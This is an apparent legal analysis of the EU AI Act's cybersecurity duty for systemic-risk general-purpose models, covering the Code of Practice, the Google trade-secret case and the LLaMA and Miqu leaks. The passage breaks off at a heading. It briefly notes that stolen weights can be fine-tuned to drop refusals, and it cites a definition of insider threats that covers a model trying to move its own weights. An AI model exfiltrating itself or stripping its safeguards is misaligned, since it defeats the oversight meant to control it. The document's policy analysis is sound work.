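# What counts as cybersecurity protection for general-purpose AI models under Article 55 of the EU AI Act

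## What the AI Act requires and of whom

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as CV-sorting tools or medical devices that use AI, and its rules get stricter as the use gets more dangerous. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which companies build products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, places extra duties on companies that make the most capable of these models, including ensuring "an adequate level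 of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 gives no further detail. To work out whether the duty covers events such as theft of the model, a leak, or a user talking the model out of its safeguards, readers have to rely on the Act's preamble, other EU laws that use the term "cybersecurity", and a voluntary code published in July 2025.

### Which models and which companies

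The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many kinds of downstream product. The Commission's text of *Article 51* places a model in a smaller class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The article also lets the Commission add a model to the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that standard.

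Comparisons of capabilities can be disputed, so Article 51 supplies a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, describes the figure as "an initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to adjust it.

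Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110* lists examples, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, and models that make copies of themselves. It also lists "model security" and "the potential to remove guardrails" as separate conditions that influence systemic risk.

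The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Under Article 2, reproduced in its current form in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the duties apply wherever the provider is based, so a developer in California has the same duties as one in Paris. They can also apply to models kept in-house. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market, and the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

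The Act is less clear about the period before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still at the research or prototype stage. Yet Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the preamble asks for cybersecurity over a model's whole lifecycle. The theft of a model during training seems to fall outside the Act if the developer never releases the model. If the model does reach the market, the Act probably covers the earlier theft, because protection at launch would do little good if a thief had copied the weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone run the model) a month before.

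### The four duties of Article 55

The duties in Article 55(1) add to those in Articles 53 and 54, which apply more widely to providers of general-purpose models and mostly concern documentation, copyright and information about training data.

| Point | What the provider must do | Standard or limit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluation | Evaluate the model, with documented adversarial testing, to find and mitigate systemic risks | Standardised protocols and tools at the state of the art |
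| (b) Risk mitigation | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks and their sources | Risks at Union level from development, placing on the market or use |
| (c) Incident reporting | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | To the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
| (d) Cybersecurity | Ensure cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | An "adequate level" |

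The AI Office, in the third row, is the Commission department that supervises these providers.

Points (a) and (b) explicitly address systemic risk. Point (d) uses the phrase only to identify the type of model, and it requires the provider to protect the model and its hardware, whereas point (b) requires the provider to reduce harm. Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, falls under point (a). Harm that customers cause with the model falls under point (b), which covers risks from use.

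Points (b) and (d) overlap, because point (b) extends to the "sources" of systemic risk and a stolen copy of a dangerous model is plausibly one. Point (c) covers serious incidents, which Article 3 defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of a model is not itself on that list, so on the definition alone a provider could fall short of point (d) well before anything happened that it had to report under point (c).

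### The preamble, phrase by phrase

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons. Two of them bear on the cybersecurity duty.

*Recital 114*, in the European Commission's text, introduces the duties and gives them two aims, which are to identify and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection. Both aims apply whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product. The next sentence begins "To achieve those objectives" and goes on to model evaluation and adversarial testing, which involves attacking a model to see how it behaves. Taken literally, this means that adversarial testing serves the cybersecurity aim as well as the risk aim. The wording is weak evidence for that reading, however, because the drafters may only have been summarising.

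The European Commission's text of *Recital 115* restates the duty in point (d) but adds "if appropriate", set off by commas, between the mention of physical infrastructure and "along the entire model lifecycle". The added words may qualify the infrastructure, which would make sense for a provider that rents its computing power and controls no building. Or they may qualify the lifecycle, which would make sense for a model whose weights the provider has already published, since nobody can guard a file that anyone may download. The second reading looks more natural in English because the phrase seems to go with the words after it, but the punctuation allows either.

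The next sentence, which matters most for the scope of the duty, concerns cybersecurity protection "related to systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks". It therefore covers one part of cybersecurity protection, and that part includes malicious use as well as attacks. Such protection "should duly consider" a list of dangers, which means giving them proper weight in decisions. This is a weaker requirement than preventing them, and weaker than "ensure", the verb used in the article itself.

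The list covers accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", and defence against cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model. Accidental leakage need not involve malice, so the list is wider than the words that introduce it. The item on circumvention is ambiguous because it refers to "safety", while the other items concern what engineers would call security. "Safety measures" may mean the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with, say, a weapon. It could also mean the security controls on the provider's own systems, though that would be an unusual name for them.

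According to the final sentence, securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", all of which are assets a provider holds, could make the protection easier. The suggested means are operational security, specific policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". They do not include refusals, filters or limits on what the model will do for a customer, but the word "could" means that the list is not exhaustive.

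### What a recital can do to an article

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, has consistently held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. It has also held that no one can rely on a recital to depart from an article or to interpret the article in a way that clearly contradicts its wording.

Recital 115 can neither add to the duty in point (d) nor take anything away from it. The recital includes the words "if appropriate", but the article protects "the physical infrastructure of the model" without that qualification. A provider therefore cannot rely on the recital to exclude the data centre from the duty. At most, the recital's wording can inform what level of protection is adequate for a provider that rents its machines.

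The recital also cannot add a duty that the article lacks. If "cybersecurity protection for the model" could not include safeguards against misuse, the mention of circumvention would have no legal effect. Recitals matter mainly where an article's wording allows more than one meaning, and a court would then normally prefer the meaning that makes sense of the recital. So a good deal depends on whether an ordinary reader could describe a model with easily defeated safeguards as badly protected in the cybersecurity sense. Even then, the recital's wording is only that protection should "duly consider" circumvention. A provider could fairly claim to have done so if it tested its safeguards, weighed the results and recorded why the remaining weakness was tolerable.

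### Whether EU law defines the word

Article 3, which contains the AI Act's definitions, defines neither "cybersecurity" nor "adequate". The amending law known as the Digital Omnibus added a few definitions, but the text of 27 July 2026 still defines neither term.

The EU defines cybersecurity elsewhere, in Article 2(1) of the Cybersecurity Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019), as "the activities necessary to protect network and information systems", their users and "other persons affected by cyber threats". Article 2(8) defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm those systems, their users and other persons.

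There are decent reasons to apply this definition to Article 55. The word is the same, both laws belong to the EU legal order, and the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of important networks, adopts the definition by express reference. The reasons against are formal but solid. The definition is expressly limited to the purposes of its own regulation. Article 3 of the AI Act also takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from an EU directive and its definition of "personal data" from the General Data Protection Regulation, but it does not take a definition of cybersecurity from any other law. The definition is best used as evidence of what the word usually means in EU law, and it does not bind anyone who applies Article 55.

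The EU Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other persons affected by cyber threats. EU law treats the digital data that such a system stores and processes as part of the system, so model weights on a server fall within the usual meaning of cybersecurity. The reference to other persons is less helpful, because without some link to a network or information system, almost any harmful event, even a road accident, would be a cyber threat. A bank customer who loses money when criminals use a model to break into the bank has that link, but someone hurt by a weapon that a chatbot helped to design may not. The definition also fits Article 55(1)(d) poorly, because it describes whom the activities protect, while the article already specifies protection for the model and its infrastructure. That wording still applies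 even if the definition is used to interpret the article.

The definition may not last. In January 2026 the Commission proposed repealing and replacing the 2019 regulation (European Parliament, *Cybersecurity Act 2*). Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026) reported that a clause on designating whole countries as cyber threats had been dropped from the text at the end of November.

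The Cybersecurity Act also uses the expression "adequate level of cybersecurity", for its certification schemes, but does not define it. The best guide to the meaning of "adequate" is the end of Recital 115, which refers to circumstances and risks. Protection that is adequate for a less capable model may be inadequate for one that could seriously help a thief attack a power grid. The word also implies that point (d) does not require perfect security, so a successful break-in does not by itself prove that the provider breached its obligation.

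### How cybersecurity got a point of its own

According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the first draft of the Act did not address general-purpose models, and provisions on them were added as generative AI spread. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text included an Article 28b on "foundation models", then a common name for large models on which others build. It listed cybersecurity alongside safety and predictability among the qualities developers had to achieve in their models. The final Act limits the duty to models with systemic risk, puts cybersecurity in a separate point, and requires protection of the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

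Moving cybersecurity to a separate point fits a view of cybersecurity as the guarding of assets. The duty covers both models and data centres, and safety and predictability don't apply to a data centre in the sense that they apply to a model. The duty therefore has to rest on something the two share, which is that outsiders may want to get into them. But the move proves little beyond that, because Parliament's list already named safety and cybersecurity separately, so the two were distinct ideas before the split. The Act is also a compromise with the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the new layout may only reflect tidying. Anyone who relies on the move also has to explain why Recital 115 of the final Act includes the circumvention of safety measures in a sentence about cybersecurity.

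### The Code of Practice

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice drawn up under Article 56 to show that they comply, until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

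The relevant code is the *Code of Practice* (2025), finalised on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*, more than 25 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. However, the Code's objectives include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Code also cannot change what Article 55 requires, so if point (d) turned out to cover more than the Code's security chapter does, a signatory would still have to meet the additional requirements.

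The caveat matters because the Code separates measures that Recital 115 groups together. Under Commitment 5, "Safety mitigations", signatories keep systemic risks acceptable through measures on the model's behaviour and on who may use it, such as refusals, filters and staged access. Commitment 6, "Security mitigations", repeats the wording of point (d) about an adequate level of cybersecurity protection and ties that protection to risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". All three come from Recital 115, which also lists the circumvention of safety measures, but Commitment 6 omits it. The Code therefore treats guarding the model as cybersecurity and covers the model's safeguards under safety mitigations. Commitment 6 also has exemptions and a detailed security goal, which matter most for the theft of weights.

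Both commitments contain the phrase "along the entire model lifecycle" but omit the recital's "if appropriate". Instead, the Code's security commitment applies to signatories until they make the model's parameters publicly available for download or securely delete them.

### Enforcement and fines

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines started to apply a year later, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

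Only the Commission supervises these providers, acting through the AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. It has had its full set of powers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures to reduce a risk, impose fines, and request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office considers technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" and expects to use these powers where dialogue is not enough. The European Commission's announcement of the start date, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes "risks to European cybersecurity" as something the rules for advanced models address.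 Those are risks that models may create, whereas Article 55(1)(d) concerns cybersecurity protection for the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of EUR 500 million, so a company with EUR 20 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 600 million. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a hearing. It must take the provider's commitments under a code of practice into account in setting the amount. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum is the same for every duty in Article 55, so it does not depend on whether a failure falls under point (b) or point (d).

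### The narrow and the broad reading

These texts support two readings of Article 55(1)(d). On the narrow reading, the point protects the model and its infrastructure against people who would steal, leak, copy or damage them, and misuse of the model by someone who has access to it falls under the risk duty in point (b). On the broad reading, point (d) also requires safeguards that withstand attack, because Recital 115 lists circumvention of safeguards among the dangers that cybersecurity protection should duly consider. The narrow reading follows the object of the article and the layout of the Code, while the broad one gives effect to a phrase in the preamble that would otherwise add little. The choice matters for a provider whose weights are secure but whose safeguards are easy to defeat. The Commission could bring a case against that provider under point (d) on the broad reading, but would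 have to rely on point (b) on the narrow one.

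## Theft of a model's weights and secrets

Both readings of Article 55(1)(d) cover the theft of a model. It is less clear whether the duty also covers the designs, code and know-how behind a model. The best-known theft from a large AI developer involved this kind of material. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.

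### The Google case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for its data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In May 2022 he began copying files from Google's network to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then set up his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

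According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The department does not list model weights among them.

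Estimates of the amount rose as the case went on, partly because they counted different things. The March 2024 indictment referred to more than 500 files, and in February 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice put the number above 1,000. By the trial, the figure was more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. Prosecutors alleged that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

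Google's monitoring caught a small part of this. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video and closed the case after Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. Later that month someone outside the company told Google about a pitch Ding had made to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his network access about an hour later, reviewed his laptop's logs and passed the matter to the FBI within days.

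At the trial, Google's security staff partly blamed the volume of data, since their software tracked six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding had copied text in a way that removed the identifying details the software looked for. Google also failed to notice that his laptop was in China while an intern was swiping Ding's badge at its California office.

On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's convictions on seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding's convictions on seven counts of trade-secret theft stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000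 fine (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). By October the Justice Department was appealing to reinstate the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but "systematic" and "brazen" at the sentencing, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The August description is more worrying for security, because it implies that even a feeble theft could go some 19 months between the first upload and the tip that exposed it.

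### Whether designs and algorithms count

Ding copied the files before the AI Act existed, so Google's security at the time could not have breached Article 55. It is unclear whether Article 55(1)(d) would cover the same theft today, because that provision protects the model and its physical infrastructure, and copying a chip design takes neither.

The last sentence of Recital 115 gives a little support for protecting more than weights, because it also mentions securing algorithms and servers. The software that spreads training across thousands of chips consists of algorithms in the everyday sense. However, the recital presents securing these assets as a way to protect the model against systemic risks. If a rival copies Google's data centre, Google's loss is mostly commercial, and trade-secret law already covers it.

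Files like Ding's would matter more under Article 55 if they helped someone get access to the model. Detailed knowledge of how a provider's servers communicate could help an intruder break into them, so losing the plans may weaken the servers' protection. The argument for coverage is stronger for a provider's training methods, meaning the recipes and code that turn data into a capable model. A thief with those could reproduce dangerous capabilities without the weights, which is the kind of systemic risk the recital addresses. It seems right to treat training methods as covered and general chip designs as mostly outside the duty.

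An older example involves know-how of this more sensitive kind. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff and its board, but not the public.

A theft can also be evidence about a company's security, whatever the thief took. Article 55(1)(d) requires a level of protection, and if an employee copies confidential files for a year without being stopped, that suggests the level is low. But companies may protect weights much more tightly than documents, so the AI Office would have to find out whether similar controls guarded the model before drawing that inference.

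### Why stolen weights are the clearest case

Weights differ from the documents Ding took because they are the finished product. At his trial, a defence expert testified that it was very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from those documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone. Someone who steals a model's weights needs enough computing power to run the model, which can be expensive for a large one, but doesn't need the engineers, data or months of training needed to build it.

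The thief also escapes most of the provider's safeguards. Filters that check what users type and what the model answers are separate software on the provider's servers, so they do not come with the stolen file. Providers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the weights, but a thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice* covers this by listing "fine-tuning attacks" among the pressures that safety mitigations should withstand. A thief who steals a version with few or no safeguards may not need to train it further. Providers often keep such versions for testing, and the Code's definition of a model expressly includes them.

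The provider cannot take back a stolen model. It can close a customer's account or withdraw a product, and the Commission can order a recall, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's machine. The provider also cannot see how people use that copy, so it cannot detect or respond to misuse. The Code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of systemic risk, so a provider could not avoid responsibility by disputing whether point (b) or point (d) applies.

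### What Commitment 6 requires

Commitment 6 of the Code deals with theft. Its purpose clause requires that the systemic risks from theft and from unauthorised access or release "are acceptable". The risk that remains after the security measures is therefore judged against criteria that the signatory sets in advance under Commitment 4. Those criteria must include a safety margin in case mitigations fail. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must improve its mitigations, or restrict or withhold the model, before going ahead.

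Because of this purpose clause, the theft of a chip design, as in the Google case, would come under Commitment 6 only if it raised a systemic risk stemming from the signatory's models. The commitment also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A provider that expects its next model to be far better at hacking should therefore plan for more determined thieves.

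Measure 6.2 requires security mitigations that meet the security goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code. Appendix 4 pairs each objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying of weights, with a means of achieving it, such as alerts when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage. Signatories can use a different means if their organisation or systems call for it, but it must achieve the same objective. They must also justify the substitution in the Model Report, the document on risks and mitigations that each signatory gives to the AI Office. Signatories may introduce these mitigations in stages as a model becomes more capable.

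This flexibility seems sensible, because a start-up that rents its servers cannot secure them the way Google does, though it makes compliance harder to check. It is simple to verify that a company encrypts its weights with a key of a given strength, but deciding whether an alternative achieves "prevention of unauthorised access" requires judgement.

### Ten professionals and a million euros

The Code's glossary defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to what ten experienced cybersecurity professionals could do in several months with up to EUR 1 million for the specific operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

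For ten people, the maximum budget of EUR 1 million comes to about EUR 16,700 per person per month over six months, or about EUR 33,300 over three. That covers good salaries and some tools. The attacker is stronger than the budget suggests, because the infrastructure already exists and so probably does not come out of the EUR 1 million. Still, this is a capable criminal gang rather than an intelligence service.

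The definition excludes states and private attackers with much more money or time than it describes. A rival company or a rich criminal group might sensibly spend far more than EUR 1 million to get a leading model. A signatory would have to consider these attackers only if they counted as "other expected threat actors", a phrase the Code does not define.

There is a good argument that the phrase covers states after all, at least for the most capable models. States have reasons to want a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and a provider that builds one would struggle to claim that it didn't expect their interest. The purpose clause supports this reading because it requires the risks from model theft to be acceptable, without distinguishing between thieves. A provider that leaves states out of its goal therefore still has to explain why the risk from a state that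 steals the model is acceptable.

The opposing argument is that the drafters gave figures for the non-state attacker and did not mention states at all. Signatories also write their own goals, which Measure 6.2 requires them to meet. A company that names a major intelligence service in its goal may be unable to meet it, so it has an incentive to leave states out. The wording does not settle the matter, but the AI Office could press providers on it, because the Model Report has to describe the Security Goal and how the mitigations meet it.

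The glossary's definition of insider threats, by contrast, sets no limit on budget and does not exclude states. It covers hostile operations by people with access to sensitive resources, including senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. It also covers a model that tries to move its own weights, and even accidental leaks. The Security Goal therefore covers an agent whom a foreign intelligence service places on the staff, though it may not cover the same service breaking in from outside. Ding fits the definition whether or not a government helped him, because he used his legitimate access to steal.

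Earlier drafts of the Code used the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five levels, and the third draft of the Code, published in March 2025, set level 3 or its equivalent as the minimum for signatories. RAND designed level 3 to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 to stop operations by the most capable institutions, mainly states. The final Code mentions the report only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their security with.

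The minimum probably did not change much as a result, because the attacker defined in the glossary closely matches RAND's description of the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop. The larger loss is that the AI Office, and perhaps customers, cannot use a numbered level to compare providers' security. Each provider defines its own goal, and the wording of those goals may not show how similar the providers' security is.

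### Appendix 4, part by part

Appendix 4.1 contains general measures that would suit almost any company. Signatories control access to their networks, using multi-factor authentication among other measures. They also filter suspicious email, set rules for removable storage devices and keep software up to date.

Appendix 4.2 protects "unreleased model parameters", which include the weights behind a commercial chatbot, because customers receive the model's answers but not the file. Signatories keep a secure register of every device and location that stores a copy, and they restrict access to those devices. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not retain data. Where appropriate, they also use confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a computer processes it. They limit physical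 access to data centres to staff who need it, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

Weights have to be decrypted to be useful, so Appendix 4.3 deals with the people and programs that work with them. Signatories authorise only those that need access and check the list at least every six months. They review the software that can reach the weights for vulnerabilities, and they limit how many people can reach the weights without going through hardened interfaces. They also use methods such as limits on how fast data can leave. Rate limits suit weights because the files are very large and a slow transfer gives the security team time to notice, but they would have done much less against Ding, whose documents were far smaller.

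To address insider threats, Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or could reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, isolated environments around models, and checks on training data. A background check at hiring cannot reveal plans that an employee makes later. In the Google case, Ding joined the company in 2019 and, according to The Wire China, began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020.

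Appendix 4.5 is about checking whether the other security measures work. Signatories arrange independent security reviews if they lack the expertise themselves. They pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and they test the integrity of their staff. Monitoring software covers all networks and devices, and a security team responds to its alerts. Outsiders must also have a secure way to report security problems. Such reports can matter, since a message from outside led Google to Ding after its own investigator had closed the case.

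Google's monitoring software recorded Ding's uploads, but recording six million events a day is of little use unless someone can pick out the few that matter. The Code requires a "timely and effective response" to malicious activity, which takes more than collecting logs, so a provider could have every tool on the list and still fall short.

### Weights get more protection than algorithms or data

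Appendix 4 protects the four assets in Recital 115 unequally. Of its 25 objectives, 11 deal with the weights, namely all those in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 and the background checks in 4.4.

| Asset in Recital 115 | Specific protection in Appendix 4 | General protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Register of copies, encryption, copying alerts, controlled interfaces, background checks | Network security, monitoring, testing, staff training |
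| Algorithms | None | The same general measures |
| Servers | Restricted physical access and inspections at sites that host weights | The same general measures |
| Data sets | Checks for tampering, but nothing specific against copying | The same general measures |

It makes sense to concentrate on weights because they are kept in a limited number of places and stealing them gives the thief the whole model. Algorithms are spread across code, documents and employees' memories, so nobody can keep a register of every copy. A researcher who moves to a competitor also takes a great deal of know-how with them, legally.

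Even so, the gap is larger than those reasons justify. A provider could store its training code with ordinary office documents and break none of the specific measures in Appendix 4. That is hard to reconcile with the recital, which mentions algorithms alongside weights. The Code's glossary also defines exfiltration to cover a model's "weights or associated assets", but it doesn't explain what the associated assets are, and no measure in Appendix 4 uses the term.

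A signatory that loses its training methods might therefore have breached Article 55(1)(d) even if it followed every listed measure, because the recital gives the Commission a basis for arguing that an adequate level of protection includes algorithms. The signatory would reply that the Commission and the drafters could have included specific measures for algorithms but chose not to. That reply would carry some weight, especially on whether the signatory was negligent.

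### What signatories disclose

Signatories publish little about how they protect weights, and the Code allows this. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their security if published. The AI Office gets the full version, unless national security law requires a company to redact parts of it. This secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders with little more than the companies' own assurances.

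In July 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI, a signatory, had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code. This is the company's own account of its compliance, so it is weak evidence that its security would stop the attackers in the glossary. The testimony from Google, another signatory, is more useful because its staff had to explain in court how their monitoring worked and why it failed. However, the testimony describes Google's systems in 2022 and 2023, before the Code existed, and Google may have changed them since.

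### After a theft

Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, they have five days from becoming aware that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach to send an initial report. The measure gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example of such a breach. This fills part of the gap in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention theft. The wording is awkward because the measure applies where a model's "involvement" led to the breach, and a stolen model is the object of a theft rather than its cause. But the glossary defines exfiltration to include transfers by any "unauthorised actor", so the sensible reading is that thefts by people count too.

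Whether the provider has also breached Article 55(1)(d) depends mostly on who the thief was and what the provider had done to stop them. If a criminal gang of the size described in the glossary takes a leading model's weights, the provider will have to explain why its security failed against an attacker it had promised to withstand. The provider is in an even worse position if an employee copies the weights to a personal account, because Appendix 4.2 calls for alerts when that happens. It has the best defence if a major intelligence service takes the weights, but that defence is much weaker if the provider never considered states when it set its security goal.

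A fine requires intent or negligence, so the company's response to early warnings would also matter. Google closed its first inquiry after Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted the files, although he had already uploaded more than 14,000 pages. If the files had been the weights of a model covered by Article 55, closing the inquiry would be strong evidence of negligence.

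## Leaked, unauthorised and deliberate releases of weights

Weights can also leak without a break-in. In the two best-known cases, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu in 2024, someone passed on a copy that the developer had shared with them or others. Neither leak could have breached Article 55, because the duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. But providers still have reasons to give weights to selected researchers, customers or testers, so it matters whether the cybersecurity duty covers copies that others hold.

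### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023. It approved researchers case by case to download the model, including its weights, according to CyberScoop. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through their own services. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The copy was on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central copy to take down. Vice reported that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

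On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the Miqu model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users found that it performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that its weights had been rounded to shorter numbers so that the model could run on cheaper machines. Mensch did not demand its removal, but left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

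### Who broke which obligation

Whoever leaked LLaMA acted without Meta's permission, and if the leaker was an approved researcher, they probably broke the terms of access. The employee who leaked Miqu probably broke the customer's contract with Mistral, or the customer's own rules. These are private obligations, and the developer can choose whether to enforce them. Mistral does not seem to have been much troubled by the leak, since Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly".

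Neither leaker would have had a provider's obligations under the AI Act. Chapter V applies to whoever develops a model and places it on the market, and a person who uploads someone else's model has not developed it. Someone who alters a leaked model can become the provider of the altered version, but under the Commission's guidelines the alteration normally has to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

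In a 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, published on the U.S. Senate website, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and which technical and administrative safeguards it had used to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving access through an online interface or a restricted environment of its own. The letter is weak evidence of what Meta did, because the senators criticised its safeguards while still asking what they were. But the AI Office would need answers to much the same questions if a provider's model leaked this way today.

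### Whether the provider answers for a recipient

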